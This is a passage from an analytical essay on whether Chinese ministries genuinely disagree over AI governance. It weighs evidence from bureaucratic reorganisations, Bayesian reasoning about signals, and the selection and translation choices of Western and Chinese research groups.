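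Lampton's chapter has a good example of an ownership dispute. In the early reform years Bo Yibo, a senior leader, wanted to put Shanghai's main shipyards into a single corporation. The yards belonged to the Sixth Ministry of Machine Building, the Ministry of Communications and several city departments, and neither ministry wanted to lose its share. Bo had to make several trips to Shanghai to negotiate. In the end a vice-minister from the Sixth Ministry became head of the corporation, and one from the Ministry of Communications became head of its board. An outsider could know every detail of this bargaining and still not know which ships either ministry thought China should build.

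The ministries with an interest in the Danjiangkou dam wanted it operated in incompatible ways. Keeping the reservoir high produces more electricity but leaves less room for floodwater, and water that goes to farmers' fields does not pass through the turbines. Planners originally put flood control first, followed by power, irrigation, navigation and fish farming, but each ministry kept trying to move its own use up the list. Giving one ministry formal charge of the dam would not have removed the conflict.

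A single document can contain both sorts of comment. In an October 2023 report on the food security bill, a committee of the National People's Congress recorded that some legislators and local governments wanted the bill to name the responsible departments and strengthen coordination among them. The committee agreed and changed the clause. It also recorded complaints that growing grain pays poorly. Only the complaints about pay concern what grain policy should do for farmers. The request to name departments need not reflect a dispute, since people who deal with several departments may just want to know which one is responsible.

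Ownership clauses, which name the lead agency for a field, matter to ministries partly because of a legal restriction. State Council Decree 695, which took effect in 2018, bars a department from using its own rules to expand its powers or reduce its legal duties without a basis in a law or a State Council act. A ministry that wants control of a new field therefore has good reason to care which agency a higher-level text names as lead, even if it is happy with the rest of the text.

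Ratifying an inspectorate would probably require China to choose a national office to receive the inspectors. The MFA and MIIT might quarrel for months over which of them runs that office while agreeing on what inspectors should be allowed to see. Both might favour inspections, or both might privately expect to weaken them in the negotiations. Rumours of a fight over who leads the Chinese delegation would therefore be evidence only of a dispute over ownership of the issue. Evidence of a substantive dispute would have to concern the terms, such as an MIIT paper rejecting access to a company's model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) after the MFA had accepted it.

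The two kinds of dispute sometimes merge. A ministry may want responsibility for an issue because it expects to decide the substance afterwards. MIIT, for example, might seek the inspection office so that it could keep inspections light, but a claim that it had this motive would need separate evidence.

### How far a signal should move an analyst

The following calculation shows how weak most of these signals are as evidence. Its numbers are invented because nobody has counted how often Chinese agencies disagree in private.

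Suppose there are 200 cases like the inspectorate, and the agencies have a real dispute in 100 of them. Agencies with different jobs usually talk about different things, so suppose they differ in emphasis in 90 of the cases with a dispute and 70 of the cases without one. Of the 160 cases where the agencies differ in emphasis, 90 involve a dispute. For an analyst who knows nothing else about a case, seeing that difference therefore raises the probability of a dispute from 50% to about 56%.

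Now suppose that the agencies publish directly contradictory texts in 50 of the cases with a dispute and in 10 of those without one, where the cause might be careless drafting or an outdated document. Of the 60 cases with contradictory texts, 50 would involve a dispute, so an analyst who saw such texts would put the probability of a dispute at about 83%.

Contradictory texts are stronger evidence of a dispute than differences in emphasis, even though they appear in only half of disputes and differences in emphasis appear in nearly all of them. Contradictory texts are 5 times as likely to appear with a dispute as without one, while differences in emphasis are only about 1.3 times as likely. The MFA's welcome and MIIT's silence are only a difference in emphasis, so on these numbers the probability of a dispute is 56%.

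After an analyst has read one MIIT document that stresses development, four more add almost nothing to the evidence of a dispute, because the same ministry wrote all of them while doing the same job. Treating all five as independent signals, each with a ratio of 1.3, would wrongly raise the probability of a dispute to about 78%.

The conclusion also depends on how common the analyst thought disputes were before reading the texts. An analyst who initially thought that 20% of cases involved a dispute would put the probability at 24% after seeing a difference in emphasis, or 56% after seeing contradictory texts. Two people can therefore read the same pair of documents correctly and still disagree about whether the ministries are in dispute.

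Even strong evidence of a dispute may not show what the dispute is about. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 200 cases, two-thirds of the disputes are only about ownership and one-third are about substance, and that contradictory texts are equally common in both kinds. An analyst who finds contradictory texts should still put the probability of some dispute at about 83%, but the probability that the ministries disagree about the policy itself at only about 28%.

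## Whether centralisation under Xi Jinping has outdated the model

Research on the 1980s may be a poor guide to how often Chinese ministries block one another today. Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012, has moved much authority from the State Council to bodies run by the Party's top leaders. Some scholars conclude that the fragmented authoritarianism model no longer describes China. Others think agencies still bargain inside the new bodies or when carrying out those bodies' decisions.

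### The case that the model is obsolete

In *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, a review of four books on Xi's rule, Harvard political scientist Perry explains that Xi wants to correct the fragmentation he inherited. She calls his goal "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined Party gives its full loyalty to one leader, but she leaves open how far he has achieved it.

Party commissions are the main institutional evidence that centralisation has outdated the model. In the original model, agencies had vetoes largely because leaders stayed out of their disputes, and a commission with a permanent office makes it easier for leaders to step in. The Party turned its leading group on cyberspace into a commission in 2018, as part of a restructuring that shifted significant authority from the State Council to the Party, according to the introduction to the think tank CSIS's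 translation of the *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies*. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, expected in *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* that the commission and its office, the CAC, would depend less on staff borrowed from ministries and have more authority over those ministries. But it also cautioned that the centralisation was "not absolute".

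Leaders also have reason to intervene when they see a technology as a national security matter. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, describes artificial general intelligence as a top-priority project within an "increasingly centralized" Party planning apparatus. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, urged the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A security minister would probably say this whoever was in charge of AI policy. A month later Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the "AI+" programme. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the meeting called mainly for more computing power, data and industrial uses of AI, and dealt more briefly with safety. The State Council evidently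 still helps direct AI policy.

The Party has also punished more than 4 million officials in Xi's campaign against corruption, according to Perry. This matters for the model because Lieberthal thought officials had begun to argue harder once leaders became less likely to purge the losers. Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung, whose work Perry reviews, describe an echo chamber in which officials repeat Xi's ideas and make a show of compliance instead of contesting policy. However, the total does not separate officials who took bribes from any who resisted a policy, and frightened officials may hide disagreements they still hold, in which case outsiders would see fewer disputes even if the actual number had not fallen.

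### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 the leadership reorganised the agencies responsible for science and data. State Councillor Xiao Jie told legislators that foreign competition and "external containment and suppression" required stronger Party leadership of science, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues note in a working paper that officials had been preparing the changes for several years.

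The main new body was the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to CSET's translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, the commission considers major strategies and policies, settles the largest questions in the field, chooses national research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. The plan's list of its powers does not mention AI. The leadership abolished four older leading groups for science at the same time, so it was consolidating coordinating bodies as well as creating one. Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023) says that the commission reports to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over MOST.

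MOST became the commission's office but lost many of its management duties. Caixin Global (2023) reported that these went to the ministries for agriculture, the environment and health, and to the NDRC and MIIT. Outside analysts disagreed about whether this was a promotion. CSET described a "weakened" ministry, while Asia Society's *Beijing’s Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* predicted a "leaner but more powerful" one. Both may be right, because an agency can lose programmes while gaining access to leaders. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST should now resemble the White House's science policy office. He is unsure how close the parallel is, because MOST has a more direct role in allocating funds.

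Sheehan names Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, as chairman of the new commission, though the Asia Society had reasonably presumed it would be Xi, who chaired many others. With Cai Qi now chairing the cyberspace commission, Xi personally chairs neither the commission above the CAC nor the one above MOST. Both chairmen answer to him, so this is little evidence that he has lost control. But a dispute between the CAC and MOST might pass through two senior patrons before it reached Xi.

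The reorganisation also created the National Data Administration (NDA), which took over some of the CAC's data powers. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) shows that the CAC gave up drafting the "Digital China" plan, promoting smart cities, and coordinating the use and sharing of important national information. The NDRC also transferred planning for the digital economy, the national big data strategy and the layout of digital infrastructure to the NDA, but it manages the NDA. According to the official explanation, existing arrangements for data security would stay broadly stable. The CAC therefore kept its regulatory work and lost tasks that had more to do with putting data to use.

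The NDA has only the rank of a deputy ministry, as the legal blog Inside Privacy pointed out, so it cannot give the CAC orders. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. But because the NDA was taking over CAC duties, a CAC official would have been a natural choice even if nobody had objected to the transfer.

Outsiders may never see the full division of duties after a reorganisation. The Party gives each affected agency a document that sets out its functions, internal structure and staff numbers, but it does not publish all of these documents (NPC Observer, 2023).

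Sheehan's guide from mid-2026 still shows MOST as the science commission's office and the NDA under the NDRC. In October 2026 the authorities inaugurated China National Data Group, a company rather than a new regulator. It is supposed to speed up the use of data and support AI, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). The State Council has reorganised its agencies every five years since 1988, so the next regular round would fall in 2028. The Party can rearrange its own bodies sooner and without the legislature's approval.

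### What is known about the NDRC's coordinating role

The public evidence for the NDRC's role is indirect. It leads AI+, manages the NDA, and has been listed second among the signatories of key AI rules since mid-2023. Singer and Sheehan also connect its rise to attempts to establish "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluations", in which officials assess how a new regulation would affect the economy and business confidence. If the NDRC could use such an evaluation to hold up a CAC rule, it would have something close to the veto in the original model. Singer and Sheehan describe the procedure but give no example of the NDRC using it this way.

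The claim that the NDRC has a coordinating role still rests on what Sheehan has heard and inferred. In 2025, Singer and Sheehan wrote that the NDRC had become a central coordinator and was challenging the CAC's dominance. Writing alone in 2026, Sheehan was more cautious and said that neither the mechanism nor its effectiveness was clear. Because he contributed to both accounts, they are not independent evidence for the claim.

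Sheehan also heard from sources that parts of the Chinese bureaucracy competed to own a new AI safety body. In 2024, as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of a network of national AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Chinese agencies debated the idea through the late summer and autumn. The government settled on an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, and launched it at the Paris AI summit in 2025. Sheehan and others heard that the association is under the NDRC.

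Bargaining tends to produce compromises such as an association that leaves its members in place, but this form may also have been chosen because it is cheap and quick to set up. If the account is accurate, agencies were still competing for jurisdiction over AI more than a year after the 2023 reorganisation. Nothing in the account suggests that they disagreed about how safe AI should be or what China should promise other governments.

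### Bargaining inside and beneath the new bodies

Agencies under a Party commission still have their own interests. The CAC and MOST each run a commission's office alongside their own work. If either were in a dispute with another ministry, that ministry might reasonably doubt that the office would present both sides fairly.

The political scientist Kjeld Erik Brødsgaard calls this combination of separate interests and Party control "integrated fragmentation". He developed the term in work on China's large state-owned companies, which had become powerful enough to pursue their own interests. The Party still appointed their top executives, however, and could move them to other companies or into government. If ministries work in a similar way, a minister might bargain hard over staff and budgets but give way on anything that could put his next post at risk. Most would therefore probably give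 way on an AI inspectorate that Xi had already endorsed.

Military-civil fusion, a policy of combining civilian and military industry and research, is a good test of whether Xi's personal leadership is enough to end bargaining. According to Lim, in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao never managed to establish a body linking the government and the military for this purpose. Xi created a commission to do so in January 2017 and chaired it himself. Its forum in October 2018 brought together military planners, the NDRC, a university, a province, an aircraft maker and the agency that supervises state-owned companies.

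Lim could not tell whether bargaining had ended. A dozen conglomerates controlled the defence sector, from research to procurement, and the policy threatened their independence. The NDRC, the state-company supervisor and the military did not appear to want the same things. However, their differences do not show that any of them could block the policy, and Lim accepts that leaders may have deliberately held back to encourage initiative. The essay proposes revising the model to give more weight to hierarchy and individual leaders. Lim's uncertainty is understandable, since the commission was only a few years old at the time, but it makes the case weak evidence for either side.

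China's early response to Covid-19 is a more dramatic case. According to Perry's account of Dali Yang's book on the outbreak, local officials in Wuhan silenced doctors and did not activate the national disease-reporting system. The director of the Chinese Centre for Disease Control learned of the virus from social media. Yang blames the "underlying fault lines" of fragmented authoritarianism, although twenty years earlier he had been optimistic that reforms would reduce them. But Wuhan's mayor was hoping for promotion, which would have given him good reason to hide bad news even from a fully united central government.

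The Diplomat (2023) argues more broadly that Xi cannot escape fragmentation because he relies on the bureaucracy to carry out policy. This is plausible, but it concerns what happens after a decision. Ministries could lose the power to block an AI treaty and still be slow to implement it.

### Whether foreign policy is different

In *Beyond Fragmentation*, a summary of their research for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick argue that the model fails in foreign policy. Foreign policy is a closer comparison for an AI treaty than dams or railways are. They describe a system of "flexible authoritarianism", in which top leaders set broad goals and let ministries, state-owned companies, the military and even private firms decide how to pursue them. Everyone understands the unwritten limits, or "bounds of the permissible", and the Party disciplines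 or replaces those who cross them.

One example is CEFC, a private Chinese company that was supposed to promote China's interests in the Czech Republic. Its senior figures faced accusations of corruption, and it failed to pay for investments it had agreed to make. A state-owned company took its place. The case shows that the Party could remove an agent that had embarrassed it, but it is weaker evidence that the Party could control that agent beforehand.

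Taylor and Garlick also suggest that apparent inconsistencies in Chinese policy are often deliberate attempts to disorient rivals. This may sometimes be true, but as a general rule it makes their view very hard to test, because both consistent and inconsistent behaviour would count as signs of a coherent strategy. An analyst who assumed that every contradiction was deliberate would also miss real disputes.

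They add that a truly fragmented system could hardly have produced such growth and innovation. But China also grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, the period in which they accept that the model worked best. Lieberthal also never described the system as chaotic.

Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their book *Fractured China*. According to Lian, in *Review*, they find little evidence of a well-planned, coherent strategy, even in some highly sensitive fields. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a strategy. Jones and Hameiri expect a strategy to specify both its goals and the steps towards them, a test that many governments would fail, while Taylor and Garlick require only broad goals.

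Flexible authoritarianism is mainly a theory of how agents behave once leaders have set a direction. If China's leaders endorsed an AI inspectorate, the theory would predict that the MFA and MIIT would both support it while using their own methods. It explains much less about how the two ministries would argue before the leaders decided.

### What provincial friction says about ministries

Much of the research applying the model to AI concerns relations between Beijing and local governments. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) proposes a hybrid model. Local governments and companies keep considerable freedom where a technology matters mainly for growth, but the Party imposes control from the top once it treats the technology as vital to national security (securitisation). Bartley thinks this has happened to AI since 2022, because American export restrictions cut off supplies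 that local subsidies could not replace. China had aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, but estimates in 2024 put it at about 30%.

One of the two plans Bartley cites for the shift dates from 2021, so the timing is less clear than he suggests. He also cites a July 2025 speech in which Xi criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries. Xi clearly wanted more control, but his complaint implies that local officials were still duplicating one another's projects three years after the shift began.

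In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh compared the 2017 national AI plan with the provincial plans that followed. The national plan used terms for international competition 14 times and terms for national security 8 times, while the provincial plans combined used them only 11 and 4 times. Anhui's plan focused more on competition from other provinces.

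The provinces also set high output targets. The national target for core AI industries in 2020 was 150 billion yuan, while the provincial targets added up to 432 billion. The provincial total is uncertain because Khanal and colleagues calculated several provinces' figures from targets for other years, and Shanghai used a different category. Without those figures, the remaining eight provinces still planned for 142 billion. For the wider group of AI-related industries in 2025, the provincial targets added up to 4.67 trillion yuan, slightly below the national target of 5 trillion, but only about half of the provinces had published figures.

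Division of labour could explain much of this gap. Provincial governments do not run China's defence or foreign policy, so they would naturally write more about local industry.

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a system of "managed pluralism", in which the state plans the energy, computing sites, chips and training that AI needs, and companies compete on that foundation. For example, a national project launched in 2022 steers data centres towards western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheaper. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and investment. Chen and Xu, in *State, society, and market*, similarly find that companies and social groups help to shape China's rules on protecting children and controlling online content. This competition and participation could exist even if China's ministries agreed completely.

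Provincial friction is therefore poor evidence of a dispute among central ministries. Provinces can depart from Beijing's priorities because they have their own money and projects and Beijing cannot watch everything they do. Ministries preparing a position on an AI treaty work much closer to the top leaders. Anhui's plan would probably describe local industry the same way whether or not the MFA and MIIT agreed about inspections, so it should not change an analyst's estimate of whether they agree.

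Provinces could still press their interests in Beijing through a ministry. Those with large computing centres might ask MIIT to oppose foreign inspections, but an analyst would need evidence that they had done so and that MIIT had taken up their case. Local governments would have a more direct effect once a treaty was in force. A city that had spent heavily on a computing centre might delay the inspectors or understate the centre's size, even if every ministry in Beijing supported the treaty. Foreign governments could easily mistake this for a split among the ministries, or for bad faith by the Chinese leadership.

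## What translations and outside reports can show

The scholars who built the fragmented authoritarianism model interviewed many Chinese officials, which few researchers can do now. Translators quoted in City Journal's *Parsing China* say that officials no longer grant interviews, which has pushed China studies back to reading speeches, regulations and Party commentaries. Some people in the system evidently still talk to foreigners such as Sheehan, but most outsiders learn about Chinese AI policy from documents. They usually read these in English, after one of a few small organisations has chosen which to translate or summarise.

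### Who translates and reports

DigiChina, a Stanford project, has published translations and commentary on Chinese technology policy since 2017. Its main funder is the Ford Foundation. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative at Harvard and MIT supported it earlier, with a grant of $250,000 announced in *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, published before the 2020 American election, Webster, who edits DigiChina, describes a loose network. More than 40 people had contributed by then, including professors, students and industry analysts, so the choice of documents probably depended a good deal on what they happened to be working on. In June 2026 the newest dated item on DigiChina's home page was six months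 old and most items there were commentary, so the project is now more useful for older texts than for following current policy.

CSET, the Georgetown centre, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. It studies emerging technology as a security question, which affects what it translates. Readers can also request particular documents through an online form. CSET was still publishing research on China in 2026, and Helen Toner, its interim director, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the centre would be "doubling down" on the American and Chinese technology sectors.

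Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a Singapore conference's profile of its founder. The profile names no funders. Concordia mostly summarises Chinese documents instead of translating them in full, and chooses those that bear on the risks of advanced AI. It was the most active of these organisations in 2026. It published a new edition of its long report on Chinese AI safety in July, and four regular briefs in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, between 10 September and 29 October.

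China Law Translate is a useful comparison because it covers Chinese law in general, so it has reason to translate dull procedural rules that an AI or security organisation would skip. Jeremy Daum, a scholar at Yale Law School's China centre, founded it, and volunteers have contributed many of its translations. Its version of the recommendation-algorithm rule was still in use in September 2026, when Cowhig's *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (2026), a post on a translation blog, linked to it, though the link does not show how much new work the project was doing.

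### What gets chosen

Accurate translations can still mislead if the choice of texts is skewed. Interpret: China, a translation archive at the think tank CSIS, publishes its selection criteria, which few such projects do. The staff consider who wrote a document, how widely others cite it, and whether it gives the "official line" or a novel argument that might affect policy. They also look for texts that show the range of debate.

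These criteria are sensible for readers who want to know what people in China are arguing about, but less suitable for judging how much disagreement there is. If twenty officials repeat the same line and one professor dissents, the archive might well translate one official and the professor, and someone reading only the translations would see an even split.

*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a 2026 study of 335 of the archive's translations, found that the translators did not systematically distort the Chinese originals. The selection and presentation of texts did more to shape the archive's picture of China. The archive mostly presented the country in terms of security competition and economic development, with bursts of attention to Taiwan.

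CSET's translations of documents from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) show how selection can affect a ministry's image. They include guidelines for cities that want to host AI pilot zones, a plan to attract foreign scientists, and the membership of an AI expert group. Someone who knew MOST only from these would think it promoted technology and recruited scientists, and would not know that it also led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews.

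The introduction to a translation can have a similar effect. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) describes a draft standard as mainly preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Its examples are pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation, copyright infringement and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Only the last is specific to one-party rule. Another editor could have introduced the same translation as a list of ordinary harms plus a political one, which would have given readers a different idea of what the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wants.

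### Safety, security and "should"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns harm that a system might cause, through accidents or misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on the system itself. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous. In *ChinAI #343*, Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, does the same with the title of a report by CAICT, the institute attached to the industry ministry.

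Even careful translators shorten "safety/security". A later issue of ChinAI refers to CAICT's "AI Safety Evaluations" in the headline and "AI Safety/Security Assessments" in the text. An analyst counting headlines about safety would include this one, but would have missed it if the editor had shortened the phrase to "security" instead.

Translation could create a disagreement between agencies that does not exist in Chinese. In early 2026 several Chinese bodies warned the public about an AI agent called OpenClaw, which its Chinese users nicknamed the lobster. AI Safety in China quotes one warning about "relatively high security risks" and gives the title of a guide from the Ministry of State Security as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The guide's Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and the earlier warning presumably did too. In English, one body seems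 worried about security while the ministry, an intelligence service, seems worried about safety.

The ambiguity also affects legal duties. Sheehan points out that the "security" assessment companies must file under the recommendation-algorithm rule could equally be a "safety" assessment. The ambiguity would also matter in treaty talks, where an offer from the foreign ministry (MFA) to cooperate on AI *anquan* might mean checking whether models are dangerous or protecting computer networks from hackers. The risks listed later in the text are usually the best guide to the intended meaning.

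Translators must also convey how binding a text is. Chinese laws usually express a duty with *yingdang*, which in everyday speech means "should". Legal translators often write "shall" or "must" instead, because "should" would make a duty sound like advice.

Summaries can err in the opposite direction. CSET's snapshot says that a 2024 document from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, sets out processes that AI companies "must adopt", but also that it is unclear how far companies will heed "these guidelines". Both descriptions are defensible, because companies tend to follow such guidance. But an analyst who compared "must adopt" with a gently worded plan from the industry ministry (MIIT) might conclude that the CAC was much stricter, when some of the difference came from the summary.

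Officials sometimes choose mild wording to obscure a policy change. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) gives the examples of a cut presented as an "optimisation" and a reversal hidden in a routine list of outdated documents. A literal translation would keep the mild wording, so a reader might need the earlier policy to see what had changed.

### The scholars' draft laws

Mistaking an expert's text for a government one is probably the most serious of these errors, because it can make an argument among professors look like a dispute among ministries. The best example concerns China's planned AI law. After the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft, groups of legal scholars wrote their own.

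The first draft came out in August 2023. A team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, called it a "model law" and an "expert suggestion draft". It proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky AI activities that would need government permission. DigiChina published an English translation and kept the words "expert suggestion draft" in the title.

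A second group, which included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, released another draft in March 2024. Its Chinese title translates as "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China", followed in brackets by *xuezhe jianyi gao*, meaning a draft proposed by scholars. CSET translated the words in brackets as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which English readers could easily take to mean a government draft on which scholars may comment.

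Some English-language commentators have mistakenly called one or the other of these texts China's draft AI law. The mistake is understandable because both are set out in numbered articles like a statute, one came from a state institution, and the government had recently promised a draft. Chinese agencies also publish official drafts for comment, as the CAC did with its generative AI rule in April 2023, and the titles look similar to foreign readers.

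The 2023 text shows that some well-connected scholars thought a new AI office with power over permits was a good idea. A reader who took the text for the government's own would conclude that Beijing planned such an office, perhaps by taking authority from the CAC, and would wrongly count the plan as good evidence of a fight over who controls AI policy.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* correctly calls the texts "unofficial expert drafts". It reports that they contained provisions on special oversight of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and on aligning very advanced AI with human values. However, it also calls them drafts of China's "forthcoming national AI law", so a quick reader might take them for successive versions of one official text.

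Because experts have influenced earlier rules, a clause that appears in several scholars' drafts is a reasonable candidate for the official version. But a clause can be popular among law professors and have no support in any ministry. No one can tell which of the scholars' ideas have survived until the official version appears.

The risk of confusion has grown since 2024. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, produced a model law in 2026. Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in October.

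### Which texts carry authority

The table below ranks the main kinds of text by their power to bind or instruct others. The ranking is approximate, and officials may take an informal instruction from a powerful leader more seriously than a published rule.

| Text | Authority | What it can show about a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and ratified treaties | Bind the state and, in many cases, companies and citizens | Very little, because the arguments usually come earlier |
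| Central Committee decisions; State Council regulations and plans | Instruct ministries and local governments; regulations also bind companies | What the ministry has to do |
| Rules from the CAC or ministries | Bind companies in the issuers' fields | What the issuers were willing to sign |
| Government drafts for comment | Official but not in force | What the drafting agency proposed at that stage |
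| Recommended standards and guidance | Not legally binding, though regulators may expect compliance | How an agency wants companies to meet its rules |
| Ministers' speeches and articles | Official statements that create no legal duties | The ministry's tasks and emphasis, usually within an agreed line |
| Official commentaries on policy | Explanations with no force of their own | How the government wants people to understand a policy |
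| Reports by state think tanks | Advice | What experts close to the ministry think |
| Academics' speeches and scholars' drafts | Personal views | Which arguments people can make in public |

Texts from the top of the government hierarchy are the best evidence of what China has decided. Outsiders can learn less from them about any one ministry, because several bodies have usually agreed on the wording. Texts from lower levels can reveal more about the reasons for a policy, but they represent the views of fewer people.

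Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected official commentaries that the central government's website pairs with policy documents, and found them "more discursive and candid" than the policies. An analyst might learn from a commentary why a clause exists, but could not treat the commentary as adding to the clause.

Xi Jinping's speeches are hard to place in the table because they create no legal duties, but ministries treat them as instructions. Atkinson and O'Bryan left top-level political news out of their collection from the CAC's website because it consisted mainly of Xi's speeches, which appear word for word on every ministry's site. A speech's appearance on the CAC's site is therefore not evidence about the CAC in particular.

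A minister's article or interview ranks well above a professor's. In March 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control of AI and for an international AI institution under the United Nations, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. His statement is good evidence of China's public position, but weaker evidence that his ministry wanted such an institution more than other ministries did, because the State Council's work rules restrict what ministers may say in public.

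A report from a state think tank belongs two rows further down. AI Safety in China reports that one such institute judged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence to be a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Wang was stating a principle, while the institute was deciding which problems governments should deal with first. The same official could agree with both, so comparing them doesn't show that the MFA takes the risk more seriously than the ministry behind the institute.

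An academic's speech carries the least authority, even if the academic advises the government and uses the same words as its leaders. In early 2024 Chinese experts were discussing "red lines" that AI must not cross, a phrase Premier Li Qiang had used at Davos that January. Li's remark made the phrase part of China's public position, but an expert's more detailed list of red lines did not become official just because Li had approved of the general idea.

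### What outsiders never see

Disputes between ministries would show up best in documents that are mostly internal, such as leaders' written instructions, meeting minutes and the files departments send to the State Council when they disagree. The NDRC, for example, reportedly has a coordinating role, but no published order assigns it.

Even technical standards can be hard to obtain. China completed a standard on labelling training data for generative AI in April 2025, but in December CSET had still not seen a public copy of the full text. In October, CSET had published a translation of the draft, eighteen months after the draft came out and six months after the final version replaced it. CSET explained this clearly, but a reader who skipped the explanation would be reading superseded rules without knowing it.

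Other documents are published and later disappear. The MOST website only keeps pages from late 2023 onwards, so Atkinson and O'Bryan had to recover the ministry's work briefings from the Internet Archive. They could not recover the text of a 2025 announcement of ethics guidelines, because the page and both documents linked to it had disappeared from the ministry's site. Anyone searching that site would therefore underestimate how much MOST has said about ethics. The removal may have been routine maintenance, so it does not show that MOST changed its mind.

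Dates can also be wrong. Atkinson and O'Bryan found a page on the CAC's website that was filed under 2024 but had a publication date of July 2025 in its footer. Someone may have edited the page later or filed it under the wrong year. This matters little for most purposes, but an analyst who wants to know which of two agencies acted first would need to check archived copies.

### What Concordia AI's counts measure

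Concordia AI's reports are among the most detailed English sources on AI safety in China, and the 2024 edition explains its methods carefully. It found an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over six months, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. It included papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially and that dealt with frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and those for scientific research. It excluded papers on smaller models, even when they were relevant to safety.

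The increase is good evidence that more researchers were working on these problems. It is harder to say whether safety had come to make up a larger share of Chinese AI research, because the total number of papers on large models was probably also growing fast. Concordia also identified 11 leading research groups. A group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of the papers. The previous edition had listed 13 groups, but Concordia had since made its criteria stricter, so the fall did not mean that interest was declining.

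Most of the groups were at universities. The others included Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a team of researchers in the United States working for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Neither represents the views of a Chinese ministry. Even a professor at a state university may write about the risks of AI out of interest or because leading conferences accept such papers.

Concordia's survey of policies is more direct evidence about the government, but the presence of a safety provision is weak evidence of its importance. The report found that policies in China's three largest AI centres aimed mainly to speed up development but also had provisions on subjects such as ethics and testing. A count of policies that mention safety would include all of these, but it would not show whether officials would accept slower development for the sake of safety, or which officials had asked for the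 provisions.

Concordia's report leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, including the protection of data and models. That is reasonable for a report on safety, but an agency that wrote mostly about data security would appear in it less often than its activity warranted. Readers might then wrongly conclude that the agency had little to say about AI risk.

Concordia cited three signs that the major powers' views were converging: China's signature of the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, its joint statement with France, and its planned talks with the United States. The first two are official acts, and all three are reasonable evidence of what China was willing to do. They don't show which ministries supported these steps or whether any ministry would accept a binding agreement.

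Concordia also has a point of view, which its founder set out in an American magazine article that Concordia reprinted in part as *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*. It may therefore notice encouraging statements more readily than discouraging ones, and because it is based in Beijing, it has reason to be tactful about quarrels between officials.

Concordia's record suggests that any such bias is moderate. It reported that the state think tank ranked loss-of-control risk low, which does not help Concordia's case. In May 2026 it published test results and reported in the headline that protection against loss of control had stagnated. Its reports are reliable guides to what Chinese institutions have published about safety, but they were not designed to measure how far ministries agree, so the counts should not change an analyst's estimate of that agreement.

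### What large collections add

Computers can search far more documents than translators choose to translate, which removes one kind of selection. Chang and colleagues used a collection of about 5 million Chinese policy documents. They compared pairs of earlier and later directives to see whether both concerned the same policy. If they did, the later directive might continue, broaden, narrow or reverse that policy.

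This can catch changes that an ordinary search would miss. China introduced its zero-Covid policy as epidemic control and abandoned it in the language of economic growth, so the documents that began and ended the policy shared little wording. Even experts find these judgments difficult. Two trained coders, choosing from five possible answers, gave the same one for about 76% of pairs. Where both thought a policy had continued, broadened or narrowed, they agreed on which of the three in only 7 of 20 cases. Chang and colleagues trained a language model that matched the experts' labels about as well as the experts matched each other's.

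Chang and colleagues then applied the model to directives on AI up to 2024. It found 1,147 cases under Xi in which a later directive broadened a policy, 86 in which it narrowed one, and 18 reversals. They conclude that China has not steadily tightened its AI policy, contrary to much Western reporting.

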